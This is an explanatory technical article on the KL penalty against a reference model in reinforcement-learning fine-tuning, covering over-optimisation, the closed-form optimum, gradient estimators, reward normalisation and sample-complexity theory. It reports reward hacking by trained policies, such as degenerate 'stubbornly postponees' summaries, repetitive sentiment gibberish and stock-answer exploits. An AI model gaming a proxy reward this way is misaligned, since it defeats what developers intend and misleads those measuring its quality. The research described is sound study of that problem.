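# The KL penalty against a reference model: how it restrains reward over-optimisation and what it costs in learning speed

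## What is the KL penalty, and what is it meant to prevent?

The KL penalty is a term that developers subtract from the reward when they train a language model or an image generator by reinforcement learning. Its size depends on how far the model has moved from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from the start of training. This distance is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the penalty its name. Developers add the penalty because the reward they can compute rarely matches what they want, and a model that changes too much to increase an imperfect reward tends to produce bad outputs that score well. The penalty applies equally to good and bad changes, so it also slows the learning that developers want.

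### Training on a proxy reward

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. In each round of training, the policy generates outputs for a batch of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each output a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The model learns only from these scores, without correct answers to imitate.

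That score is nearly always a proxy for the true reward, which is whatever the developers want, such as a summary that a careful reader would find faithful. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that developers maximise a proxy because nobody can measure the true reward on millions of samples. In experiments, a stronger, held-out "gold" reward model often stands in for the true reward, so that researchers can observe how the proxy diverges from it.

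The classic proxy is a reward model trained on human preferences. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two summaries of the same Reddit post was better. They then trained a network to score summaries so that the difference between two scores predicts the log odds that a person prefers the first. Such a network also learns biases, in this case towards longer summaries. When people had edited a summary to improve it and the edit made it shorter, a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for human evaluators. A policy can exploit that bias to earn reward by writing longer summaries.

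Where a program can check the output, developers often use a rule instead of a reward model. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) rewards a mathematical answer only for being correct. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, a software repair system whose reward comes from comparing the generated patch with the real one. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert considers these rewards much less prone to exploitation than reward models. They are still proxies, since a right answer can follow from wrong reasoning.

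A third option is to have a language model judge the output given the prompt, and to use its verdict as the reward. This extends training to tasks that no simple rule can grade, but it requires extra computation and introduces any biases the judge has. A model judge can also supplement a rule. In *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026), a baseline with a language-model reward averaged 2.3 points higher across five mathematics benchmarks than one trained on outcomes alone.

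Image generators fit the same scheme, though less obviously. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps until a picture remains. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treated these steps as a chain of decisions, each corresponding to a token in text, in a method called denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) defines the state as the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action is the slightly cleaner image that comes next, and the policy is the distribution from which the generator draws it. The reward is given once, when the picture is finished. Because each step is a random draw from a known distribution, the trainer can compute its probability exactly, and the update raises or lowers the log-probabilities of all the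 steps according to the final score.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Many papers call it reward hacking. Stiennon and colleagues produced it on purpose by training policies against an early version of their reward model, some lightly and some heavily. People then compared the policies' summaries with ones written by the posts' own authors. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people preferred the policies' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human judgement.

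One of the posts came from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics. The heavily optimised policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and later mentions harm to his "long term fitness progress". Its summaries of other posts use much the same wording. A landlord "stubbornly postponees" a fridge repair, an employee "stubbornly postponees" a password replacement, and several summaries end in "pls halp". As Stiennon and colleagues note, the summaries keep the gist of each post, but nobody would choose them.

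The reward model had been trained on comparisons of fairly ordinary summaries. Text like this is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data, so the model extrapolates when scoring it. Some of the resulting scores are too low, which does no harm, but others are too high, and an optimiser that searches for high scores will find those.

### The penalty and its optimum

If the errors lie mostly in unfamiliar territory, one remedy is to charge the policy for going there. KL divergence supplies the measure. For a policy π and a reference model ρ it is the average, over outputs drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities:

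KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / ρ(y) )

The sum runs over all possible outputs y for a given prompt. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a plain one and a flattering one, and the reference model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Training brings the policy to 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is then 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1), which is −0.294 + 0.805, or 0.511 nats. A policy that always flattered would have a divergence of log 10, about 2.3 nats. The order of the two distributions matters, and swapping the policy and the reference would change the first figure to 0.368. Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of a book on learning from human feedback, calls the version with the policy first the reverse KL. It becomes large when the policy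 puts substantial probability where the reference puts little.

With the penalty in place, training maximises

E[r] − β · KL(policy, reference)

where E[r] is the average proxy reward of the policy's outputs and β, the penalty coefficient, is the price of each nat. In the standard form β is the same for every prompt, sample and token, which makes the penalty uniform.

This objective has an exact solution. Write

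π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. A little rearrangement turns the objective into β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is at best zero, when the policy equals π*. In words: take the reference model, multiply the probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and rescale. Lambert calls the result the "reward-tilted reference". A large β tilts it slightly; a small β piles the probability onto the highest-scoring outputs.

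In the example, let the proxy reward be 0 for the plain answer and 1 for the flattering one. At β = 1, the optimal policy flatters 23% of the time, up from 10%. At β = 0.2 it does so 94% of the time, and at β = 0.1 almost always. The only reward in the formula is the proxy, so these rates are the same whether the flattering answer deserves its score or the reward model is mistaken.

By this formula, the penalty guards best against mistakes that the reference model rarely makes. Each tenfold drop in an output's probability under the reference model adds 2.3 · β to the reward that the output needs to become as likely as a normal answer. At β = 0.1, a string a billion times less likely than a normal answer must therefore score about 2.1 points higher. A competent reference model makes gibberish far less likely than that, so the penalty protects strongly against it. The penalty gives little protection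 against flattery that the reference model already produces one time in ten.

In practice, training moves toward this optimum but may stop well short of it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues estimated the optimum for a simple sentiment reward. A significant gap remained after two million sampled continuations, but longer training closed most of it.

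### From the formula to the training loop

Summing over every possible text is infeasible, so in practice the trainer estimates the divergence from the samples the policy already generates during training. Lambert gives the procedure in a few lines of code. The policy generates a response, and both models compute the log-probability of each token in it. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability from the policy's gives a number per token, and the sum of these numbers estimates the divergence. A token with probability 0.6 under the policy and 0.2 under the reference contributes log 3, or 1.10. A token with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4 contributes −0.29. The estimate from a single response can therefore be negative, even though the true divergence is always at least zero.

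When later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the expected sum of the token-level divergences equals the divergence between the two distributions over whole responses, as Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) set out in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*. A trainer can therefore apply the penalty at each token and add the reward model's score at the end. For an image generator, the corresponding sum runs over denoising steps.

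The algorithms that carry out the update also use the advantage, which is how much better a sample scored than the average for its prompt. A positive advantage makes the sample more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), usually uses a second network, the value model, to predict the expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has no value model. It samples a group of answers to the same question and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. The common form then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two answers out of eight are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, this gives the correct ones an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6.

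Both algorithms also limit the size of each step through clipping, which is easily confused with the KL penalty. PPO computes the ratio of each token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that generated the sample. Once this ratio rises above a bound (typically 1.2) for a token with positive advantage, or falls below one (typically 0.8) for a token with negative advantage, pushing it further does not improve the objective. Clipping limits change only relative to the previous policy, which is replaced every round, so small changes can accumulate. Ten rounds that each raised a token's probability by a fifth would multiply it by about six. The KL penalty restrains this slow drift because it measures the policy's total distance from a fixed reference model.

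The term "KL penalty" can be confusing because Schulman and colleagues also tried one in place of clipping, with a coefficient they too called β. Their version penalised divergence from the previous policy rather than from the reference model. On seven simulated robotics tasks, its best setting scored 0.74 on a normalised scale, against 0.82 for clipping, and clipping became the usual choice. Clipping can also be used without a penalty against the reference model, as in *AgentMath* (2025), which trains with GRPO.

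### Where the penalty came from

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied the idea to small recurrent networks that wrote melodies and molecular formulas. They first trained a network on data and kept a fixed copy of it, then used reinforcement learning to improve the outputs while penalising divergence from the copy. They wanted to preserve what the network had learned from data and keep its outputs varied, and they argued that hand-written rewards "often cannot be fully trusted". Their music reward encoded textbook rules such as staying in key. A network trained on those rules alone drifted until the fixed copy assigned its notes probabilities close to those of random notes, while the penalised networks stayed nearer to real melodies. The network could also exploit the molecule reward by producing long strings of carbon atoms, which the researchers fixed by amending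 the reward.

Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the method to a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using rewards learned from human choices. Their modified reward, r − β · log(π/ρ), is still in use. They gave three reasons for the extra term. It acts as an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping probability spread over many outputs. It keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. It was also part of the task in their story-continuation experiments, because people judged only the style of a continuation and the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic.

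A test without the penalty helps to separate these reasons. When the policy was trained on a sentiment classifier's score alone, it answered every prompt with strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus produced different gibberish with about the same score. Evidently the penalty worked by keeping the text close to natural language, not just by encouraging variety, though this did not make the content good. In another run by Ziegler and colleagues, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull toward natural language intact, and the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt.

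They also met a practical difficulty. Runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed a target distance and let β adjust:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

If the target is 10 nats and the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 15, the raw error of 0.5 is clipped to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. β keeps rising at each update until the divergence returns to the target, and falls when the divergence is below it. Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 10 nats for the sentiment task and 6 for a task that rewarded vivid description. For summarisation they used a constant β of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

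Stiennon and colleagues kept the same term a year later, with a reference model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. They wanted it to encourage exploration and deter the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. They also wanted it to keep outputs from straying too far from those the reward model was trained on, which is the defence against over-optimisation. To study over-optimisation, they varied β to produce lightly and heavily optimised PPO policies.

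The adaptive controller stayed in use for some years. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used it and also discarded any run whose final KL divergence from the original model exceeded 20, because large divergences tended to coincide with repetitive reward hacking. According to Lambert, developers have since returned to a small constant β, and some now omit the penalty.

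## Why does a fixed penalty slow learning?

When β is constant, each nat of divergence incurs the same penalty throughout training. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the total penalty grows, while the reward for a good output stays the same. The penalty's pull back towards the reference therefore cancels a growing share of the reward's contribution to each update.

### The gradient of the penalised objective

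An optimiser follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises the objective fastest. For a single prompt the objective is

J = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / ρ(y) ) ]

A change in the weights alters π(y) in two places, in front of the bracket and inside the logarithm. The product rule gives

∇J = Σ ∇π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / ρ(y) ) − β ]

The final −β drops out, because the probabilities always sum to one and so their changes sum to zero. Writing ∇π(y) as π(y) · ∇log π(y) then turns the sum into an average over the policy's own samples:

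∇J = E[ ( r(y) − β · log( π(y) / ρ(y) ) ) · ∇log π(y) ]

*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation in full and uses it to check how trainers implement the penalty. Without a penalty, the formula would contain only r(y), so adding the penalty is equivalent to replacing each sample's reward r with an effective reward, r − β · log(π/ρ).

Unlike an ordinary reward, the KL-penalised reward depends on the policy, so it shifts during training, as *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) points out. Suppose a response has reward 1 and probability 0.01 under the reference model, and β is 0.2. At the start, the policy equals the reference and the penalty is zero. Once the policy produces the response 10% of the time, the penalty is 0.2 · log 10, or 0.46. At 50% it is 0.78, which leaves an effective reward of 0.22. By the same formula,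 responses that have become rarer than they were under the reference receive a bonus, which further narrows the gap in effective reward.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe the same process in image generators in *GARDO*. As the policy improves, its divergence from a static reference can make the penalty dominate the reward term, and the updates shrink. In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhang (2026) rewrites the effective reward as β · log(π*/π), up to a constant that does not affect the gradient, where π* is the reward-tilted optimum. The weight on each sample therefore measures how far its probability is from that optimum, and it falls to zero as the policy approaches it.

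### A two-response example

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The better one has probability 0.01 under the reference model and earns 1 more in reward. Let p be the policy's probability of the better response and θ its log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). Training starts from the reference, where the log-odds θ₀ are about −4.6. The gradient with respect to θ is

p(1−p) · [ 1 − β · (θ − θ₀) ]

The factor in front of the bracket is present with or without a penalty. It is small when either response is rare, because the policy then seldom samples both and there is little to compare. The bracket is the reward difference of 1 minus a penalty term proportional to the change in log-odds. Learning stops when the two are equal, at θ = θ₀ + 1/β.

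| β | Final probability of the better response | Time to reach probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 108.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 123.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.600 | 164.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.355 | never |

The times are for gradient flow, in which θ moves continuously at a rate equal to its gradient. The unit of time is arbitrary, so only the ratios between the times matter.

The penalty causes most of its delay late in learning. Without it, the climb from 0.01 to 0.1 takes 95 units and the climb from 0.1 to 0.5 takes 13. At β = 0.2, the first climb takes 115 units, about a fifth longer, and the second takes 49, nearly four times as long. Comparing the two runs early on would therefore show little difference. By the time the policy reaches 0.5, the bracket has fallen from 1 to 0.08.

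The example has one adjustable number and exact gradients, whereas a real run adjusts a language model's weights, which are shared across all prompts, using gradients estimated from samples. The penalty grows with distance from the reference model even without these simplifications.

### Smaller updates, a lower ceiling and less exploration

At β = 0.1 the better response still ends up almost certain, but the policy takes 14% longer to reach the halfway mark. A developer could make up for that with more computation. At β = 0.25 more training cannot raise the probability of the better response above 0.355, the optimum of the penalised objective. The two effects can look alike on a learning curve, because a run nearing a low ceiling also improves slowly.

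A fixed penalty limits performance more when the desired policy lies further from the reference. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tests penalties from β = 0.001 to 0.3 on a model with half a billion parameters. It compares them with a method that does not tie the model to the reference and instead rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training. On the MathIR task, the model trained with the strongest penalty found at least one correct answer in eight attempts on 20.7% of problems, against 81.6% with rehearsal. On the PantryPlan task, the same penalty did slightly better than rehearsal, 82.5% against 79.7%, and kept the solutions much more varied. The initial policy was already varied on PantryPlan, so staying near it preserved that useful variety.

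The penalty discourages exploration because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's. Raising a response to probability 0.5 gives a log-ratio of 0.5 if the reference probability was 0.3, and 3.9 if it was 0.01. Novel behaviour is by definition rare under the reference, so it is penalised most. If the better response in the example had a reference probability of one in a million, then at β = 0.1 its final probability would be 0.02 instead of 0.996, for the same lead in reward. A policy that seldom produces a behaviour also seldom receives the reward for it, and has few chances to discover anything that builds on it. In a counting test by He and colleagues, image generators trained on one to nine objects had to draw ten. The generator trained with β = 0.04 succeeded 9% of the time, and the one trained without a penalty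 succeeded 28% of the time.

A fixed penalty slows learning more when the reference policy is narrow. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) held the average behaviour of a reference policy fixed at 60% of the best possible performance and reduced only its spread. As the spread approached zero, the reference gave almost no probability to the alternatives the learner needed to try, the KL terms and gradients exploded, and learning slowed or failed.

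### Equal rewards keep their reference odds

The closed-form optimum allows an exact statement of how much the reference model continues to matter. Dividing the formula for one output a by the formula for another output b removes the normalising constant:

π*(a) / π*(b) = ( ρ(a) / ρ(b) ) · exp( ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β )

The final odds are the reference odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference in reward. In the two-response example at β = 0.2, multiplying the reference odds of 1 to 99 by exp(5) gives about 3 to 2, or the probability of 0.6 in the table.

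GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between two outputs that earn the same reward, as all correct answers do under a right-or-wrong rule. The exponential is then exp(0), or 1. If the reference model writes one valid proof fifteen times as often as another, so does the optimal policy. Lowering β does not change this, because β drops out of the formula when the rewards are equal.

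When the rewards differ, β determines how much an output's probability under the reference model can outweigh its reward. In one simulation, one output has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability under the reference of about −4.05, while another has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of about −5.95. The optimal policy gives them equal probability when β is 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. Above that value, it favours the output with the lower reward.

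The penalty slows learning, but it also helps keep outputs varied by preserving the reference model's odds between equally rewarded ones. Without it, the objective doesn't favour any of these outputs over the others, and training may drop all but one. He et al. trained a small diffusion model to learn several separate clusters of high-reward points. With a large β the model failed to raise its reward, and with a small β it collapsed onto too few clusters.

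### One price for accurate and false rewards

The penalty β · log(π/ρ) does not depend on the true reward. Suppose that two responses each have a reference probability of 0.01 and a proxy reward of 1, while every other response has a proxy reward of 0. One of the two is excellent and the other exploits a flaw in the reward model. They receive the same penalty at every stage of training and end at the same probability, 26% each at β = 0.25. Raising β to 0.5 lowers the exploit to 7%, but it lowers the excellent response to 7% as well. This is why He and colleagues argue for penalising only the samples whose reward looks false.

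A uniform β penalises every nat of divergence equally, but it still restrains some kinds of change more than others. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide a reasoning model's work into writing out a solution, which takes hundreds of tokens, and deciding whether to accept it or try again, which they treat as a single choice. Because the penalty on a response is summed over its tokens, they conclude that it holds back the writing far more than the deciding. Their argument is based on the number of tokens, but a token whose probability has not changed adds nothing to the sum, so the imbalance is large only where training changes the writing throughout.

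Summing the penalty over tokens can also steer a policy towards an exploit. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers training without answer keys, where a response earns reward if its final answer agrees with the majority of the policy's other responses. The policy can earn that reward by reasoning better, which changes many tokens, or by settling on one stock answer, which changes only the few tokens at the end. The summed penalty is therefore much larger for better reasoning, which developers want, than for the stock answer, which they added the penalty to prevent.

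### In the reward or in the loss

Two training runs with the same β can also experience quite different amounts of drag, depending on how the software computes the penalty. Three sample-based estimates of the divergence are common. With π and ρ standing for the probabilities of a sampled output, they are

k1 = log(π/ρ)

k2 = ½ · [ log(π/ρ) ]²

k3 = ρ/π − 1 + log(π/ρ)

The first, k1, is the log-ratio described earlier. Many developers prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less. It is also right on average if the policy can produce everything the reference can.

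The trainer can put any of these estimates in the reward or in the loss. In the reward, the estimate is a plain number that reduces the sample's score, as in the modified reward that Ziegler and colleagues used. In the loss, it is a separate term that the software differentiates with the rest of the loss. The choice matters because differentiating a good estimate of the divergence may not give a good estimate of its gradient. Tang and Munos (2025) warn in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that it usually gives the wrong gradient.

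Putting the k1 estimator, log π(y) − log π_ref(y), directly in the loss adds random noise to the gradient without penalising drift from the reference model. The reference probability does not depend on the policy's weights, so differentiating k1 leaves only ∇log π(y), which averages to zero over the policy's samples.

Liu and colleagues compare the forms by working out the number that multiplies ∇log π(y) in each. For the true gradient, derived above, that number is log(π/ρ). Using k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss gives exactly this multiplier. Using k3 in the loss, which is GRPO's usual form, gives 1 − ρ/π. The two expressions are nearly equal when π is close to ρ, but they differ more as π moves away from ρ. For an output whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.5, the true multiplier is 3.9, while the k3 multiplier is 0.98 and can never exceed 1.

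In the two-response example, whether k3 slows learning less than the true KL gradient depends on β. With exact averages, k3 in the loss changes the gradient to p(1−p) − β · (p − 0.01). At β = 0.25 the better response then ends at a probability of 0.75, against 0.355 under the true KL gradient. At β = 0.1 it ends at 0.90, against 0.996. Compared with the true gradient, k3 pushes back less on outputs that have become common and much more on outputs that the policy has nearly abandoned. If the worse response falls from 0.99 to 0.005, its multiplier is −197, where the true gradient would have −5.3. In an actual run the policy seldom samples such an output, but the update is very large when it does.

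Liu and colleagues compared the loss forms by training two mathematics models with GRPO at β = 0.5, a very heavy penalty. The scores are averages over several mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Multiplier of ∇log π | 7-billion-parameter model | 1.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 19.0 | 16.0 |
| No penalty | 0 | 41.4 | 31.3 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 41.8 | 30.9 |
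| k2 in the loss | log(π/ρ) | 29.6 | 24.0 |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − ρ/π | 31.4 | 24.1 |

Using k1 in the loss gave about the same scores as using no penalty, as expected from the derivation. The two working forms, k2 and k3, roughly halved the gain from training. k2 held the policy closer to the reference and made training steadier, while k3 scored slightly higher on the larger model. Liu and colleagues recommend k2 for its correct gradient and its stability, but their benchmark scores are not evidence that it learns faster.

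Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 in the reward, which that comparison omitted, at four values of β from 0.05 to 1. Training was stable, and the models performed better than with k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the average relative gain over k3 in the loss for Qwen2.5-7B was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. Llama-3.1-8B gained more on mathematics (16%) than on science. With k3 in the reward, training partially or completely collapsed at every β. Putting k1 in the loss, which had not hurt scores in Liu and colleagues' experiments, destabilised the Llama model at three of the four values.

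These results seem to conflict. If k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss have the same gradient, they should perform similarly, but one clearly beat k3 and the other did slightly worse than k3. The larger β in one study may explain part of the difference. Another part may arise because the proof of equivalence treats a whole response as a single action, whereas trainers usually compute the loss token by token.

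Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that the token-by-token penalty ignores how an early token affects which tokens can follow, and so how far the rest of the response diverges. If the first few words commit the policy to an unusual line of argument, most of the divergence comes later. A penalty in the reward can count that later divergence against the early tokens, whereas a penalty in the loss counts only each token's own change in probability. Yao and colleagues modify GRPO to give each token the sum of the log-ratios from its own position to the end of the response. In their main large-model test on mathematics, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in sixteen attempts, and the policy drifted less than with the usual penalty in the loss. At least in that setting, part of the penalty's apparent harm came from penalising the wrong tokens.

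### What β means when rewards are normalised

How much the penalty slows learning depends on the ratio of β to the scale of the reward. GRPO changes that scale from prompt to prompt because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the policy succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). Yao and colleagues show that the reward part of the gradient is therefore multiplied by 1/√(p(1−p)), while a KL term in the loss is not. The multiplier is 2 for a prompt the policy solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves 1% of the time. A β of 0.04 then acts like 0.02 on the first prompt and 0.004 on the second.

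Normalisation also changes how far the optimal policy lies from the starting policy. When β is large, the divergence between the two with raw rewards is approximately p(1−p)/(2β²), where p is the success rate, so it is about 25 times smaller at a 1% success rate than at 50%. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) calculates that normalised rewards make the divergence 1/(2β²) at any success rate. Hard prompts gain the most from this, since raw rewards would leave their optimum close to the starting policy.

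In the two-response example, normalisation can remove the ceiling, because the better response's lead in reward, previously fixed at 1, now grows as that response approaches certainty. With exact averages and the true KL gradient, this lead outweighs the KL penalty all the way from the reference to certainty if β is below about 0.4. At β = 0.5, a policy starting from the reference stops at a probability of 0.38, but one starting above 0.91 would continue to certainty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) finds the same pattern in a general analysis of GRPO. The probability of success can settle at more than one value, depending on β and the reference model's own success rate, and certainty is almost always one of them.

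The small size of real groups limits how far the lead can grow. In a group of eight with at least one success and one failure, the multiplier cannot exceed about 3. If all eight answers are correct, as on prompts the policy has mastered, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal. Only a KL term in the loss still acts on the policy, pulling it back towards the reference.

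Even with the penalty in the reward, the trainer must choose whether to subtract it before or after normalising. Liu and colleagues advise subtracting it first, so that reward and penalty are rescaled together and keep the balance that β sets. This works when one standard deviation is used for the whole batch, but it can fail badly when each group is normalised separately. If all the answers in a group are correct, they differ only in their penalties. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then cancels β, so a tiny coefficient has as much effect as a huge one. Yao and colleagues observed training collapse with this arrangement and instead add the penalty after computing the advantages.

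Some developers drop the division by the standard deviation, partly because it also magnifies noise. In an example from Liu and colleagues, rewards of 0.99999 and 1.00001 become advantages of about −0.87 and +0.87. Removing the division strengthens the penalty relative to the reward, even if β stays the same. *Plan-R1* (2025) trains a trajectory planner with rewards between 0 and 1. Their standard deviation is at most one half, so the division at least doubles the reward signal. Without it, and with a β tuned for GRPO, the KL term dominates and suppresses improvement. Plan-R1 divides by a fixed constant instead, which restores the scale without making it depend on the prompt.

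## Why does theory say that KL regularisation needs fewer samples?

Several theorems show that a KL penalty, or the closely related entropy bonus, speeds up learning, whereas in the previous section the penalty slowed it. The results differ because the theorems measure how quickly a policy approaches the optimum of the penalised objective, while developers usually want to know how quickly the reward rises. A policy can reach the penalised optimum and still earn much less reward than it could.

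### Fewer ratings for the same accuracy

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) models post-training as a contextual bandit, where a learner sees a prompt, gives one response and receives a noisy rating. The learner has to estimate the unknown reward function from these ratings. It aims for a policy whose penalised objective is within ε of the highest possible value.

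Without a penalty, the number of ratings needed grows as 1/ε², so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times the ratings. With the penalty, Zhao and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of

D²/β² + 1/(βε)

ratings, times a factor that depends on the range of rewards and on how many reward functions the learner considers possible. Only the second term depends on ε, so once ε is small, ten times the accuracy takes ten times the ratings. The algorithm spends the first term on responses from the reference model, fits a reward function to the ratings and tilts the reference model towards it. It then collects the remaining ratings on the new policy's responses and fits the reward function again to all the data. Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound: in the worst case, every algorithm needs at least the order of 1/(βε) or 1/ε² ratings, whichever is smaller.

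D² measures how well the reference model's responses cover the range of possible responses. It is the largest possible ratio of two candidate reward functions' squared disagreement on one response to their average squared disagreement over the reference model's responses. If D² is small, ratings of ordinary responses can also be used to estimate the rewards of unusual ones. When the reward is a linear function of d features, D² is of order d for a well-chosen reference policy, but it may be far larger for a reference model that almost never produces some kind of response.

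Other assumptions give weaker results. If we assume only that no policy within a certain KL distance of the reference makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference does, the sample requirement becomes C/(βε), so poor coverage multiplies the whole requirement. If people compare pairs of responses instead of rating them, the requirement grows by a factor of e^B, where B is the largest possible reward. Throughout, Zhao and colleagues assume that the learner can compute the optimal policy for any estimated reward function exactly, so their theorem covers the number of ratings but not the computation needed to train the policy.

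### Why small errors cost so little

Suppose that a reference model gives two responses equal probability, that one earns 0.1 more reward than the other, and that β is 0.1. The optimal policy under the penalty chooses the better response 73.1% of the time. A learner that overestimates the difference as 0.11 would choose it 75.0% of the time. Compared with the optimal policy, the learner's average reward is 0.0019 higher, but its penalty is higher by slightly more, so the net loss is about 0.0001. If the learner's error is twice as large, the loss is about 0.0004.

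The loss is quadratic in the error because the penalised objective is strongly concave, so it curves downwards from a single peak and is almost flat near the top. Without a penalty, the objective is linear in the probabilities, and the best policy always gives the response with the higher estimated reward. An error of 0.01 can then make the learner choose the wrong response every time and lose up to 0.01, about a hundred times as much as with the penalty.

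In general, a policy's shortfall equals β · KL(π, π*), where π* is the penalised optimum. An error Δ in the estimated reward shifts log-probabilities by Δ/β, up to a constant, so for small errors

shortfall ≈ Var(Δ) / (2β)

where the variance is over the responses the policy gives. After n ratings the errors are typically of order 1/√n, which makes the shortfall of order 1/(βn). Setting this equal to ε gives the 1/(βε) in the theorem. Earlier analyses of KL-regularised learning bounded the shortfall by the size of the error instead of its square, and so arrived at 1/ε² even with a penalty.

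The approximation holds only when errors are small compared with β, so as β shrinks, the learner must gather more ratings before the fast rate begins.

### Logarithmic regret

A second group of theorems concerns regret, the total shortfall of all the policies a learner uses over T rounds. Without a penalty, the worst-case regret of any algorithm grows at least as fast as √T. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with the penalty, this growth can be kept to (1/β) · log T, times factors for the complexity of the reward function. They do not assume that the reference model covers everything. Their algorithm is optimistic, which means that when a response's reward is uncertain, it uses a value at the high end of what the ratings allow and so tries the response. They also prove a similar bound for tasks with several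 steps.

Here too, a small β removes the advantage. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) studies repeated choices among K options over T rounds. It proves that when β is below about √(K/T), every algorithm can have regret of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, the same as without a penalty. With 10 options and 100,000 rounds, the threshold is 0.01.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, find the same division when the learner has only a fixed dataset of n samples. The shortfall is of order M/(βn) when the penalty is strong and √(M/n) when it is weak. M is the number of prompts times the number of responses times a coverage coefficient. This coefficient is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the penalised optimum to its probability under the reference. It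 tends to grow as β falls, and in the earlier two-response example it rises from 2.7 at β = 1 to 99.6 at β = 0.1.

Simpler algorithms can depend much more heavily on β. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) studies a method that uses its current estimate without optimism or pessimism, and contrasts the rates of log T and 1/ε with the classical √T and 1/ε². According to Ji and colleagues, the method's offline guarantee includes a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

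### Faster convergence to a different policy

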